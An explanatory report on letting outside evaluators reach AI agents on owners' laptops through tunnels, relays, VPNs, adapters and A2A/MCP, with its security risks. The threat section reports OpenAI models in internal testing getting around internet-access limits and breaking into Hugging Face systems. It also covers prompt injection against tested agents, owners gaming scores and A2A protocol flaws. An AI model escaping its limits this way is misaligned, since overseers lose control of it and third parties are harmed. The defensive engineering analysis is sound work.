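# Giving external evaluators secure access to AI agents running on local machines

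## Why an evaluator needs to reach an agent on someone else's machine

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and data that let it carry out tasks, such as searching files or running other programs. In an external evaluation, an outside party, the evaluator, sends the agent test inputs and scores its behaviour. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it. The agent may well run on the owner's machine, such as a laptop or company server, where it can access the owner's code, files and keys.

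External evaluators have typically tested the largest AI models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model requests over a network, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An agent that a developer has just started on a laptop has no such interface, and testing the model alone would miss a good deal. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the software around the model, which feeds it inputs and runs its tool calls, as part of what an evaluation tests, because restrictive software can limit what a capable model does. The evaluator therefore needs access to the whole agent, which runs on a machine that doesn't accept outside connections.

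### Why a request from outside does not arrive

A program that accepts requests listens at an endpoint, which consists of an address and a port. The address identifies a machine, and the port is a number that identifies which program on that machine should get the traffic. During development the address is usually the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which only programs on the same machine can normally reach. If the agent listens at localhost:8080, an evaluator who sends a request to that address will be calling port 8080 on their own computer. *Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* (Cotton, Vegoda and colleagues, 2013) sets out the official register of special addresses, which rules out the whole block beginning with 127 as a destination for traffic between machines, apart from exceptions for a few protocols.

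The owner could instead let the agent listen at the laptop's address on the home network. That address often begins with 192.168, a range that the same register lists as private, so traffic to it can travel within a home or office but not across the internet. Many households use the same private addresses, so such an address does not identify a unique machine on the internet.

The household's router has a public address, which all the machines inside share through network address translation. When the laptop opens a connection to a website, the router assigns the connection a public port and records which private address and port it stands for. The website replies to the public port, and the router uses the record to forward the replies to the laptop. An unsolicited request from outside matches no record, so the router cannot forward it. Machines behind such a router therefore normally have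 "no permanently visible public ports" (Srisuresh, Ford and Kegel, 2008, *State of Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Communication across Network Address Translators (NATs)*).

Companies add firewalls, which filter traffic by rule. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009) explains that the US standards agency NIST advises organisations to block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit. Many firewalls also keep a table of open connections, which they use to let in replies to connections made from inside. A new request from outside needs its own rule. Giving every machine a public address would therefore not solve the problem. Srisuresh and colleagues expected firewalls to keep filtering in much the same way even on networks without address translation.

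Outgoing connections usually work, though, and a tunnel uses one. A program on the owner's machine, the tunnel client, connects to a relay, which is a server with a public address. The evaluator sends requests to the relay, which forwards them to the client over that connection.

The usual alternatives, according to ngrok, a company that sells a tunnel service, are a virtual private network, a public address for the machine, or a port forward, which is a standing router rule that sends traffic for one port to one machine on the local network. AgentBeats, a platform where agents test and compete against one another, has distributed a software package with instructions for participants to enter their own public address and port. That works for someone with a rented server. On a home or office machine, it means changing the router or firewall, and unless the owner adds a filter, anyone on the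 internet can try to connect to the same port.

### Three ways to arrange the test

Organisers of software competitions faced a similar choice long before AI agents. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) distinguished "Data-to-Algorithms", in which participants download the test data and send in their results, from "Algorithms-to-Data", in which participants send their software to a central computer that holds the data. With an AI agent, the evaluator can send the tests to the agent's owner, or the owner can send the agent to the evaluator. A live connection is a third option, which lets the agent and the test collection both stay where they are.

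The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how a US research programme tested software for detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. Each research team packed its detection program into a container, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container on its own hardware against data the teams had never seen, and posted the results. AgentBeats similarly lets participants register an agent as a container image. This keeps the tests secret and lets the evaluator know which program produced the answers. However, the owner has to hand over the program, and it has to run without its developers at hand to fix it, which the TrojAI report describes as a real burden for research code. The burden is greater for agents, because their files, keys and internal services must either travel with them, which few owners would accept, or be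 replaced with stand-ins, which means the evaluator tests a somewhat different agent. The evaluator also has to run code from someone it doesn't know.

Sending the tests to the owner reverses these risks. Giskard's *Run local evaluations* and the documentation of Maxim AI, another testing company, both describe a software library that the owner installs. The owner wraps the agent in a short function, which the library calls with each test input. Maxim AI recommends this during active development, to avoid redeploying the agent after each change, and for agents too complex to put behind a simple interface. The agent can run without anything leaving the machine. But the owner now controls the computer that receives the test inputs and the pace at which they arrive. TrojAI's organisers rejected this "take-home evaluation" because it allowed manual intervention, including people solving the problems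 themselves.

Evaluators can also take their tests to the developer. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues want the largest developers to host such visits continuously, though they acknowledge that people on site may accidentally see trade secrets. Such a visit is excessive for one developer with one agent on a laptop.

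With a connection, only messages pass between the two sides. The owner keeps the agent's code and files, and the evaluator keeps the scoring rules and every test it has not yet sent. The owner reveals the agent's answers and leaves a live way into the machine for as long as the session lasts. The evaluator reveals each test input when it sends it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who tests a model through its owner's API has to trust the owner not to train on the questions. It cites a survey of research papers which estimated that evaluators had leaked 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to the makers of closed models in this way. Sending tests through a tunnel to an owner's laptop carries the same risk. The evaluator also cannot directly see what is answering at the other end.

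Both sides have practical reasons to accept these terms. Owners test the agent they actually use, with its real tools and data, and ngrok notes that a code change takes effect at the next request. Airia's *How to Red Team Any AI Agent in Your Ecosystem* (2026), a vendor's post, pitches this approach to companies with many agents on the grounds that the agents "stay where they are" and are all tested with the same attacks, scoring and report format. Evaluators save work as well. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) argues that developers' effort grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks when each needs a separate integration, whereas an agent that supports one common message format needs only a single integration to work with any number of assessors.

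A tester and an agent that share a protocol still need a network path through any firewall between them. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) says that its tester and the agent under test can sit behind firewalls because they talk over a standard protocol, but the protocol alone does not provide that path. Several testing companies provide it with a tunnel. In Confident AI's *Introducing Confident Monitor*, a client on the owner's network connects outwards, receives evaluation requests and passes them to an internal endpoint. LangWatch's *Local Development* describes a command that opens a tunnel to a port on the developer's machine and sends the company's test runs through it.

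### The Vijil test of 2025

ngrok's *How Vijil built a trust layer for my first AI agent* (22 September 2025) describes a test by Vijil, a company that scores agents for reliability, security and safety. The agent reads the latest commits in a Git repository, which records the history of changes to a piece of software, and explains how the changes benefit users. It runs on the computer of its author, Joel Hans, and sends its prompts to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hans worried that it might leak business logic from the code or make things up.

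Hosting the agent properly would have meant arranging certificates, encryption and access control for something still in development. Vijil had instead built ngrok's software into its own Python package, so that starting an evaluation sets off four steps:

1. Vijil creates a service account, an account for a program rather than a person, inside Vijil's own ngrok account. It comes with a token unique to the owner, the tunnel token, which entitles the owner's machine to open a tunnel.
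2. Vijil's package delivers that token to the owner's machine along with another one that protects the agent's endpoint. This endpoint secret must accompany the evaluator's requests.
3. ngrok creates a temporary public endpoint at a random web address.
4. A rule at the endpoint accepts requests only from the addresses of Vijil's service. Such a list of permitted addresses, with everything else refused, is an allowlist.

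Hans also wrote a small adapter that turns Vijil's messages into calls to the agent and returns the answers. Vijil then sent tests that asked the agent to answer a question about the capital of France, summarise everything the previous user had asked, and analyse a confidential board-meeting transcript. Hans did not upload the agent, and Vijil did not run his code on its own network. The endpoint was to disappear when the evaluation ended.

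This is ngrok's own account. Hans is the company's head of content, and Vijil builds on its product. The article describes how the controls should work but doesn't report any attempt to get past them, so it is good evidence of their design but weak evidence of how well they work.

### Who could take or change what

All four steps mainly keep outsiders away from the endpoint. The temporary address also limits how long Vijil itself can send requests. But a session involves more than the two parties who agreed to it, and any participant, including those two, could do damage.

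- Strangers on the internet need only the address to start trying. ngrok warns its users that a shared address is public as soon as it exists. A stranger who got through could question the agent and take whatever it can read, run up the owner's bill with the model provider, or set off the agent's tools and so change files. A stranger with a stolen tunnel token might open a tunnel in the owner's name and answer the tests with some other program.

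- The relay operator carries every message. ngrok obtains and renews the certificate for the public address, so in the ordinary set-up its servers can decrypt what the evaluator sends. An operator, or an intruder in its systems, could copy tests and answers, alter either, or lift the address restriction.

- The evaluator receives all the answers, and the answers of an agent that reads source code may contain source code. The evaluator could keep them, lose them in a breach, or send requests that have nothing to do with the agreed test. It often supplies software too: Vijil's package runs on the owner's machine, with whatever permissions the owner's account gives it.

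- The agent can cause harm while every person involved behaves well. Evaluators send hostile inputs on purpose, among them prompt injections, which are texts that an agent reads as data but follows as instructions. An agent that gives way could disclose keys, delete files or send data elsewhere. Hans's agent passed commit histories to its model without first removing keys and personal data, a filter that ngrok's article leaves for later. More capable systems need no hostile prompt. Charnock and colleagues recount how OpenAI's models, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

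- An owner who wants a good score controls the computer on which the agent runs. Hans read Vijil's test inputs in the agent's logs for an innocent reason, a security score that looked too good. Another owner could read them to tune the agent to the test, put a stronger agent in its place for an hour, or type the answers by hand. Repeating the test and publishing only the best result takes even less effort. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. They also warn that whoever runs a computer can claim to run one program while running another, and propose secure enclaves, processors that shield a program and sign a statement of what it is, as the remedy.

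## How a tunnel carries requests to a machine that accepts no incoming connections

Suppose an agent listens at localhost:8080 on its owner's laptop, and an evaluator wants to ask it for the capital of France, one of the questions in the Vijil test. The tunnel client on the laptop has already connected to the relay. The evaluator sends the question to the relay, which writes it into that open connection, and the router lets it through as it would a website's reply. The client then opens a second connection, from the laptop to itself, and delivers the question to port 8080, where the adapter calls the agent. The answer travels back through the client and the relay.

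The connection and the requests therefore run in opposite directions, which vendors tend to obscure when they call tunnels "outbound-only". Anthropic points out in *Architecture and components* that the phrase "describes the connection, not the requests carried over it". The firewall detects only an outgoing connection, but someone outside decides when a program on the laptop runs and what input it gets.

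Anthropic wrote that guide for its MCP tunnels, which, like OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel of 2026, let AI models on the company's servers call tools inside a customer's private network. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for such calls.) Neither company built its tunnel for testing agents, but the architecture is the same because a service on the internet has to call a program on a private machine. Both companies also document their tunnels in more detail than most testing companies do.

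### SSH remote forwarding

SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection, and it has long included a way to build a tunnel. The owner needs an account on a server with a public address, which then acts as the relay. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Connection Protocol*, specify the exchange:

1. The SSH client on the laptop connects to the server and logs in.
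2. The client sends a request called "tcpip-forward", which names an address and a port on the server, and the server starts listening there. If the client asks for port 0, the server picks a free port and replies with its number.
3. When the evaluator connects to that port, the server opens a new channel inside the existing SSH connection and tells the client the evaluator's address. The client must refuse the channel unless it asked for forwarding from that port.
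4. The client connects to localhost:8080 and copies bytes in both directions.

A channel is a separate stream within the connection, so one SSH connection can carry many requests at once. The address in step 2 determines who can reach the agent. With "localhost", only programs on the server can connect. With "0.0.0.0", the server listens on all its IPv4 addresses, and anyone on the internet can try to connect unless another filter blocks the traffic.

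The owner's firewall must allow an outgoing connection to the SSH server, usually on port 22, which some company networks block. The tunnel can carry streamed answers and long agent runs because SSH copies bytes without interpreting them and the protocol sets no time limit on a request. If the connection breaks, every channel in it closes, and the owner or a script has to reopen the tunnel. Ylonen and Lonvick specify that forwarded connections are independent of the login session, so a request in progress can continue after the session ends.

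iximiuz Labs' *Tunnel a Local MCP Server Through Pomerium* is a worked example. The developer opens an SSH tunnel from a machine that the internet cannot reach to a gateway running Pomerium, a program that checks who is calling. A request without credentials gets an error from the gateway and never enters the tunnel. Because the developer runs the gateway, no tunnelling company carries the data, but somebody has to maintain and defend a server on the public internet.

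### A relay with a public web address

Commercial services such as ngrok rent out the public server that a tunnel needs. The ngrok client opens one encrypted connection on port 443, the port for ordinary secure websites, and ngrok's web servers listen at the owner's public web address. Owners who can't install ngrok's software can connect with a plain SSH client instead.

The firewall must permit the outgoing connection on port 443. By default, it must also permit one on port 80, which the client uses to check whether ngrok has revoked a certificate. If the network blocks port 80, the owner can move the check to port 443 or turn it off, but ngrok warns that without the check, a third party might use a revoked certificate to intercept the traffic.

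Cloudflare's *Quick Tunnels* documents an even simpler service. A single command with the local port number produces a random address ending in trycloudflare.com, and the owner doesn't need an account. The simplicity comes with several limits:

- Anyone with the address can use the service behind it. The owner can restrict access to certain email addresses, but visitors must then type a code into a browser, which an automated evaluator can't do.
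- A tunnel carries up to 200 requests at a time and answers any more with an error.
- Quick tunnels don't support server-sent events, a common format for sending an answer piece by piece as a program produces it.
- Cloudflare gives no uptime guarantee, and each new tunnel has a new address.

Cloudflare's client uses port 7844, and a firewall that permits only web traffic will block that port. UDP and TCP are the internet's two main ways of sending data. According to Cloudflare, the client switches from UDP to TCP if the firewall blocks UDP on port 7844. If the firewall blocks both, the client can't create a tunnel.

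These limits matter for evaluations because LangWatch uses quick tunnels by default to test agents on developers' machines. LangWatch says the tunnels delay server-sent events, while Cloudflare says they don't support them at all. In either case, an evaluator can't count on seeing an answer as it is generated. This doesn't affect LangWatch's own tests, which expect each answer in one piece. But LangWatch advises using the tunnel during development and running "the test suites you rely on" against a deployed address, which suggests it doesn't consider quick tunnels reliable enough for results that matter.

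The agent can restart without disturbing the tunnel, which keeps forwarding to the same port. According to ngrok, its client reconnects by itself if the laptop moves to another Wi-Fi network. If the client stops, the address stops working and ngrok returns an "endpoint is offline" error. A restarted quick tunnel gets a new address, which the evaluator needs before it can continue. LangWatch's command updates the address automatically, but after a crash its records keep the dead tunnel's address until someone reruns the command or corrects the address by hand.

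### A WebSocket that stays open

Some evaluators run the relay themselves, so the agent needs no public web address. They usually use a WebSocket, a web connection that stays open and lets either side send a message at any time. The tunnel client in Confident AI's *Confident Agent* keeps one open to the company's evaluation server. The client can return answers whole or as a stream, including server-sent events.

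Only the evaluator's server accepts connections from the internet, and tunnel clients must present a key to connect. A stranger who finds the server's address cannot send the agent questions directly, which makes this setup safer than a public web address. The drawback is that the evaluator must also operate the relay.

The firewall must permit an outgoing connection on port 443. Confident AI's *Set Up the Confident Agent in an Air-Gapped Environment* recommends allowing all outgoing traffic on that port because the company's addresses may change. This contradicts NIST's advice to block outgoing traffic that the organisation hasn't expressly permitted. The guide's other option, a rule for the relay's hostname, is much closer to NIST's advice. Confident AI adds that a network with no outgoing access cannot use the tunnel, so its owner would have to install the whole testing platform inside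 the network.

Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Red Teaming with Network Channels* describes the same design for simulated attacks on internal AI systems. The security company lists "air-gapped systems" among the uses, but the client needs an outgoing connection, so the term cannot be literally accurate. Each channel has its own connection address and credentials and can serve several targets, so a customer who sets one up to test a single agent may also give the evaluator a path to others.

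Neither company publishes much about timeouts, but *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes how an open-source system handles them. In this system, a central server, the parent, runs file and shell operations on other machines, the children. If the parent cannot reach a child, the child opens a WebSocket to the parent. The parent sends a test signal every 30 seconds and disconnects if it receives nothing for 90 seconds. The child then tries to reconnect, at first after one second and later at intervals of up to 30 seconds. A call times out after ten minutes by default, so an agent that works on one task for an hour would need a longer timeout.

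An agent's work can continue after a call times out, which matters more than the exact time limit. When Zhang and Jiang ran a command that exceeded its time limit, the call returned after about three seconds, but the command kept running and later created its file. They also cut off the caller one, three and ten seconds into a 12-second command. The work continued every time, and the next call had to wait for it, in one case for seven seconds. In an evaluation, an agent could still be changing files after the evaluator has marked its test as failed, and those changes could disturb the next test.

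An open connection doesn't prove that the agent works. After Zhang and Jiang killed a child process, the parent process's records still listed the machine as online. Confident AI offers a better check, a button that sends a request to the internal endpoint and waits for the answer.

### Long polling

OpenAI's tunnel client asks for work, where the WebSocket designs have the relay send it. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* and the documentation of the client set out the exchange:

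1. An OpenAI product sends a request to an endpoint on OpenAI's servers, which place it in a queue for that tunnel.
2. The client sends an ordinary web request to ask whether there is work. If the queue is empty, the server holds the request open for a while before it answers, which is what makes the polling "long".
3. When work arrives, the server returns it as the reply, and the client passes it to the program on the private network.
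4. The client posts the result in a separate web request, and OpenAI's server delivers it to the product that asked.

The private program never needs a public address. The firewall must let the client reach api.openai.com on port 443.

Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, explains that OpenAI chose an "operationally boring" transport, ordinary outgoing web requests, because companies' firewalls and proxies already handle them. This transport also lets the client fetch only as much work as it can process, so a burst of requests waits in OpenAI's queue instead of piling up on the customer's machine.

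Both are good reasons, but neither rules out a WebSocket. Confident AI's client also uses port 443, and Linglong protects its children by allowing at most 16 calls at a time through each tunnel. Long polling's remaining advantage is that every step is a complete web request, which makes failures easier to trace. But it has had trouble with idle connections, and OpenAI had to improve how the client handles polls that break off while waiting behind a proxy.

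The tunnel supports streaming because it can forward server-sent events before the final result, but time limits are a problem for long runs. OpenAI allows each request 120 seconds from entering the queue to the final response, and progress messages don't extend the limit. Suppose an evaluator sent ten tests at once through such a tunnel to an agent that handles one at a time and needs 25 seconds for each. Four would finish within 100 seconds, and the other six would miss the deadline. The queue can hold 1,000 requests per tunnel, far more than such an agent could answer in time. The evaluator could avoid this by sending tests more slowly. For longer tasks, the adapter could return a job number immediately and let the evaluator request the result later.

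When the client is disconnected, requests fail until it returns. If the connection breaks while a message is being sent, the sender may not know whether it arrived. Resending it might make an agent send the same email twice, but the message may be lost if it isn't resent. Version 0.0.11 of OpenAI's client deliberately does not resend notifications, which are messages that expect no reply, when their delivery is uncertain. It also enforces the deadline on the customer's machine, so that expired work stops there as well.

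### Private overlay networks

A virtual private network puts both machines on one private network that exists only in software. WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, encrypts whole network packets and sends them over UDP. Each machine holds the other's public key and a list of the private addresses the other may send from. At least one machine needs an address the other can reach, so the evaluator would normally run a server that listens on a UDP port, and the owner's laptop would contact it first.

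Tailscale, a service built on WireGuard, distributes the keys and tries to connect two machines directly, even when both are behind routers. It uses a technique called hole punching, in which each machine gets the other's public address and port from a server they can both reach, and both send packets at about the same time. Each router records the outgoing packets and accepts the other side's packets as replies. If this fails, the traffic goes through a relay.

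*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (2026) tested a similar method on IPFS, a network in which users' computers store and exchange files directly. The relay's location made no measurable difference to whether the direct connection succeeded, and a slow relay made little difference. This suggests that a distant relay is unlikely to prevent an evaluator from connecting directly, though the result may not apply to Tailscale, whose implementation is different.

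The firewall has to permit outgoing UDP for WireGuard, while Tailscale can fall back to a relay on port 443. Since the network carries packets of every kind, streaming works as usual and the overlay doesn't limit how long a request can take. With WireGuard, a laptop that changes Wi-Fi networks keeps its private address, and connections can often continue after a short gap.

An overlay network has the drawback of exposing more of the laptop to the evaluator than a tunnel does. A tunnel to port 8080 leads to one program, whereas a machine on the same overlay network can try every port on the laptop, which might include a database or file-sharing service the owner has forgotten about. Access rules can limit the evaluator to one port, but someone has to write them correctly. The evaluator can't directly reach programs that listen only on the loopback address. The agent is usually one of these,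 so the owner has to make it listen on the overlay address or forward requests to it.

### OpenAI's objections to the alternatives

Kurylenko rejects third-party relays and VPNs as ways to reach a private tool. A relay company is one more supplier to review, sign a contract with and trust, and it learns who connects to whom. A VPN gives broader network access than such a narrow task needs.

The objection to relay companies applies to the Vijil test, where the owner had to trust ngrok as well as Vijil. But OpenAI avoids a third party only because it runs the relay itself. An evaluator that copied this design would have to build and secure its own relay, which a small testing company may do less well than a specialist. The owner would also have to trust one organisation with both the relay and the evaluation. Anthropic's tunnels instead run over Cloudflare's network, with a second layer of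 encryption inside so that Cloudflare cannot read the messages. This addresses the most serious part of the objection, but the extra contract and the dependence on another company's servers remain.

Kurylenko's case against VPNs is persuasive for a short test of one agent. It is weaker when an evaluator has to reach several machines over months, because one network with careful rules may be easier to check than several separate tunnels. He is also describing his employer's product, and he offers no measurements or incidents to compare the options.

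### How much delay a tunnel adds

Zhang and Jiang provide some of the few published timings. They compared four ways to read or write a file: locally, by a direct web request to a child on another machine, by a request the parent forwards to the child, and through a WebSocket the child opens to the parent. Before timing each remote path, they checked that it could retrieve a value stored only on the child, so that they would not count calls that ran on the wrong machine. The table gives median delays in milliseconds.

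| Operation | Same machine | Direct request | Forwarded by parent | Reverse WebSocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 4 KiB | 2.29 | 16.56 | 17.40 | 13.24 |
| Read 64 KiB | 3.08 | 35.70 | 36.84 | 41.60 |
| Read 256 KiB | 4.81 | 447.50 | 451.35 | 91.81 |
| Write 256 KiB | 3.74 | 59.06 | 71.25 | 49.27 |

The WebSocket tunnel was almost five times as fast as direct requests for the largest read, but it reused an open connection while each direct request opened a new one. Zhang and Jiang warn against treating the difference as a property of the transport. With 16 small reads at once, the tunnel was slower, with a median of 38.01 milliseconds against 22.86 for direct requests. In a separate test of calls that also carried session information, the forwarded path took 138.9 milliseconds and the tunnel 141.1, so the extra processing affected the time far more than the route did.

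A software fault can cause most of a tunnel's delay. An early version of the tunnel took over 90 milliseconds for a call that later took about 11. The sending computer was holding back small packets until it received an acknowledgement, which the receiving computer was delaying. Changing one network setting fixed the problem.

Delays of this size hardly matter for an agent that spends several seconds on each answer. But the figures come from one pair of machines, and each direct or forwarded median is based on 63 timings, while the tunnel's is based on only 12 per run. Zhang and Jiang also recorded 95th percentiles but published only medians for these paths, so the figures don't show how slow the occasional very slow call was. They did not measure how long reconnection takes, how the tunnel behaves on different networks, or how it compares with SSH. The tests used fixed scripts and no AI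 model. The child also connected straight to the parent, so the figures don't include the delay that a commercial relay would add.

### Risks that come with the tunnel itself

Anyone who can run a tunnel client on the laptop can let requests past the firewall's rules on incoming connections without asking an administrator. The tunnel opens no port on the machine to the internet, but the agent still reads whatever comes through, so a malicious prompt works as well through a tunnel as through an open port. ngrok's assurance that the machine "stays closed" and Cloudflare's advertisement of its standard tunnels as having "No attack surface" leave out this risk. As iximiuz Labs puts it, the tunnel "does not add security to anything". Protection has to come from checks at the relay, at the adapter and around the agent.

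The test also depends on the relay. Pingoru's *Agents experiencing tunnel connection errors* (2024), a copy of a notice from ngrok's status page, records an incident on 17 July 2024 that lasted four hours and 45 minutes and affected some users in regions from the United States to Japan. Their clients got error 3200, the same code that ngrok gives when an owner's client has crashed, so an evaluator could not tell from the code whether the relay or the owner's client had failed. If the scoring software counts this error as a wrong answer, an outage at the relay lowers the agent's score. The software should instead record the test as missing and run it again.

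Security staff may struggle to tell an evaluator's tunnel from an intruder's. Intruders who have broken into a computer also run tunnel clients there, so they can get back in through a firewall that blocks incoming connections. In the network's logs, both tunnels can appear as a long-lived encrypted connection from a laptop to a well-known relay. Staff may cut off a laptop in the middle of a test or, if they get used to evaluators' tunnels, ignore a real intrusion. Cloudflare's quick tunnels make this worse because there is no account to check, although Cloudflare reserves the right to investigate their misuse.

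An evaluator can make its tunnel easier to identify by using its own hostname for the connection. ngrok recommends this to companies whose customers run the ngrok client, and it also offers dedicated addresses, so that customers can recognise the traffic in their logs and permit it specifically. A familiar name is weak evidence on its own, because an intruder can register a plausible one. Before the test, the owner should therefore tell the security team which laptop will connect, to which hostname and during which hours, so that the team can investigate any tunnel that doesn't match.

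## Limiting what the evaluator can call

A tunnel leads to a port, which often serves much more than the agent. Web programs divide their functions into routes, such as /chat and /admin, and a tunnel client that forwards everything to localhost:8080 makes every route on that port reachable from outside. On a developer's machine, the routes may include an administration page without a password, a list of past conversations or a debugging console that runs whatever code a visitor types. Developers leave such pages unprotected because normally only programs on the same machine can reach them, but the tunnel lets the evaluator reach them too.

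Even a small program can expose routes that its author didn't write. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for CS 6501 Workshop on Building AI Agents* teaches students to put an agent behind a single route, /task, and make it public with ngrok. The example uses FastAPI, a Python library for web services, which by default adds a documentation page and a machine-readable list of all the routes. The list reveals little here, but in a larger program it would show a stranger what to try. The example also listens on 0.0.0.0, so other machines on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to call the agent without going through ngrok. The loopback address would have been enough, because ngrok's client runs on the same laptop.

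### An adapter with one operation

The owner can keep the other routes out of reach by pointing the tunnel at an adapter on a different port, which offers one operation:

```
listen on 127.0.0.1, port 8090

for each request:
    if it is not a POST to /evaluate:      reply "not found"
    if the endpoint secret is wrong:       reply "refused"

    body = read at most 20,001 bytes
    if body is longer than 20,000 bytes:   reply "too large"

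    data = parse body as JSON
    if parsing fails,
       or data has any field except "message",
       or "message" is empty or not text:  reply "bad request"

    answer = run_agent(data.message), stop it after 10 minutes
    if the agent fails or runs out of time:
        write the details to a local log
        reply "agent error"

    reply with {"answer": answer}
```

The size check comes before parsing, so an enormous message can't fill the laptop's memory. The check for extra fields is easy to leave out, but it matters because many agent programs accept optional settings along with a message, such as the model, standing instructions or list of tools. If the adapter passed on the whole request, the evaluator could change those settings and end up testing an agent that the owner doesn't use. Error details stay in the local log because they often contain file paths and sometimes keys.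 The time limit has to stop the agent itself, because Zhang and Jiang found that work can otherwise continue after the call has ended.

The adapter controls the form of a request but not what the caller asks the agent to do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an experimental server in Google's Gemini CLI that lets a remote program drive the coding agent on a developer's machine. Even if the interface to such an agent only let the caller send a message, the caller could still ask the agent to edit files or run commands. Whether the request succeeds depends on the agent's tools and the sandbox around it.

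### A registered function

The owner can also do without a local port. Confident AI's *Handler Mode* describes a version of the company's tunnel client that calls a function in the owner's own code. The owner writes and registers the function, and the client loads it once at the start and runs it once for each test input. Each client process accepts exactly one function. The evaluator has no other routes to guess, and other programs on the laptop have no port to call. If the function fails, the client reports the failure for that input and continues the test. The error message appears on the company's platform, so the function should catch errors and return a plain notice, as the adapter above does.

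The drawback of handler mode is that the testing company's code runs in the same process as the agent, where it can read the agent's memory, including any keys. An owner who uses a web adapter can instead run the tunnel client under a separate user account with few permissions.

Maxim's *How to test local endpoints?* and Giskard also use functions, through libraries that run on the owner's machine. Giskard's function receives a list of messages, each with a role and a text, and returns the agent's answer. Maxim's sample function sends each test input to the agent's web address and waits up to 30 seconds for the reply. With Maxim's function, the agent still needs a local port but no tunnel, because the call comes from the same machine.

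### A2A and MCP

A function written for Giskard won't work with Confident AI, so developers have to write one for each. A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, avoids this by giving agents a common way to exchange tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and the kind of login it requires. A caller sends a message, and the agent either replies at once or opens a task. Long runs don't have to fit into one web request, because the caller can follow a task by asking for updates, receiving a stream of them or registering a web address for the agent to notify.

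MCP connects an agent to tools under its control, whereas A2A connects independent agents that hide their internal workings from each other (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *A2ABREAK*). *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* uses both. The evaluator's agent sends a programming problem over A2A, and the agent under test returns source files. The evaluator then compiles and runs the files through two MCP tools, so the agent's owner doesn't have to give the evaluator access to a compiler.

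An owner should be wary of giving an evaluator access to the MCP server that the agent uses. The server lists all its tools, and a caller with access could search the files or query the database directly. This would test the tools but not the agent's decisions about when to use them. If an evaluator supports only MCP, the owner can present the whole agent as a single tool that takes a message and returns an answer.

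| Interface | What the evaluator can call | What the owner has to write | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel to the agent's own port | Every route on the port | Nothing | Exposes administration and debugging pages |
| Web adapter | One route | A small web program | Other programs on the laptop can try the port |
| Registered function | One function | A function for each testing company | The company's code shares the agent's memory |
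| A2A server | Messages, tasks and notifications | One server for all A2A evaluators | More operations to secure |
| The agent's MCP server | Every tool it lists | Nothing | Bypasses the agent |

### AgentBeats

AgentBeats is an evaluation platform built on A2A. Its evaluator is an agent, called the "green agent", that sets tasks for the "purple agent" under test and scores it. The AgentBeats paper argues that a common interface avoids the custom adaptations that make a tested agent differ from the one in use.

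*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five operation modes designed to reconcile standard assessments with practical constraints on openness, privacy and reproducibility. The AgentBeats tutorial describes the relevant arrangement for an agent that stays with its owner. An assessment starts with a message that gives the green agent a web address for each participant. The agents can run on different machines, and owners keep their model keys on their own infrastructure. Since the green agent needs only an address, a tunnel's public address should work as well as a rented server's.

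The tutorial also calls for agents to start every assessment without memories or files from earlier ones. This is hard on a laptop where the agent's usual files help make the test realistic. The owner could copy the working folder before each run and restore it afterwards, but that wouldn't undo an email the agent had sent.

For public rankings, however, GitHub's servers run the agents from containers, and the benchmark's author approves each result before AgentBeats displays it. An owner who can't hand over a container can still take part in an assessment but can't enter a ranking this way.

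The platform's largest trial was a five-month competition that attracted 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the approach works for many kinds of test, and the variety supports them. The competition is weaker evidence that the approach is easy to adopt. *Position* (2026), a conference paper that makes the same case, says adoption takes "minimal additional effort". The organisers, in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), counted more than 1,300 teams in January. Even if every agent came from a different team, over 500 teams produced none that Liu and colleagues count. Those teams may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to A2A, but the published totals don't show why. The totals also don't show whether the interface is secure.

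### Security flaws in A2A

Lotfi and colleagues looked for flaws in the A2A specification, version 1.0.0. They used language models to turn its text into 929 formal statements, and then built a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions between them. They searched this model for attacks by a participant who obeys every rule, in a system where everyone has turned on every optional safeguard. They found 11 vulnerabilities, several of which could affect a test session:

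- Conversations have no owner. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and any logged-in client who knows another client's identifier can add a task to that conversation. The answer may reveal what the other client discussed, and the added text can influence later answers. If colleagues use the agent during a test, the evaluator could get at their work this way. Running a separate copy of the agent for the test prevents this.

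- Agents describe their own skills. A signature on an agent card proves who published it but not whether the agent can do what the card lists.

- Identity gets lost when one agent passes work to another. If an agent further down the chain asks for a login, the user receives a request that appears to come from the first agent. The user can't tell who will get the credentials, and a dishonest agent in the middle could keep them. An owner would be wise to refuse any login request that comes up during a test.

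- A task that is waiting for more input has no time limit, so one unanswered question can hold up a test indefinitely.

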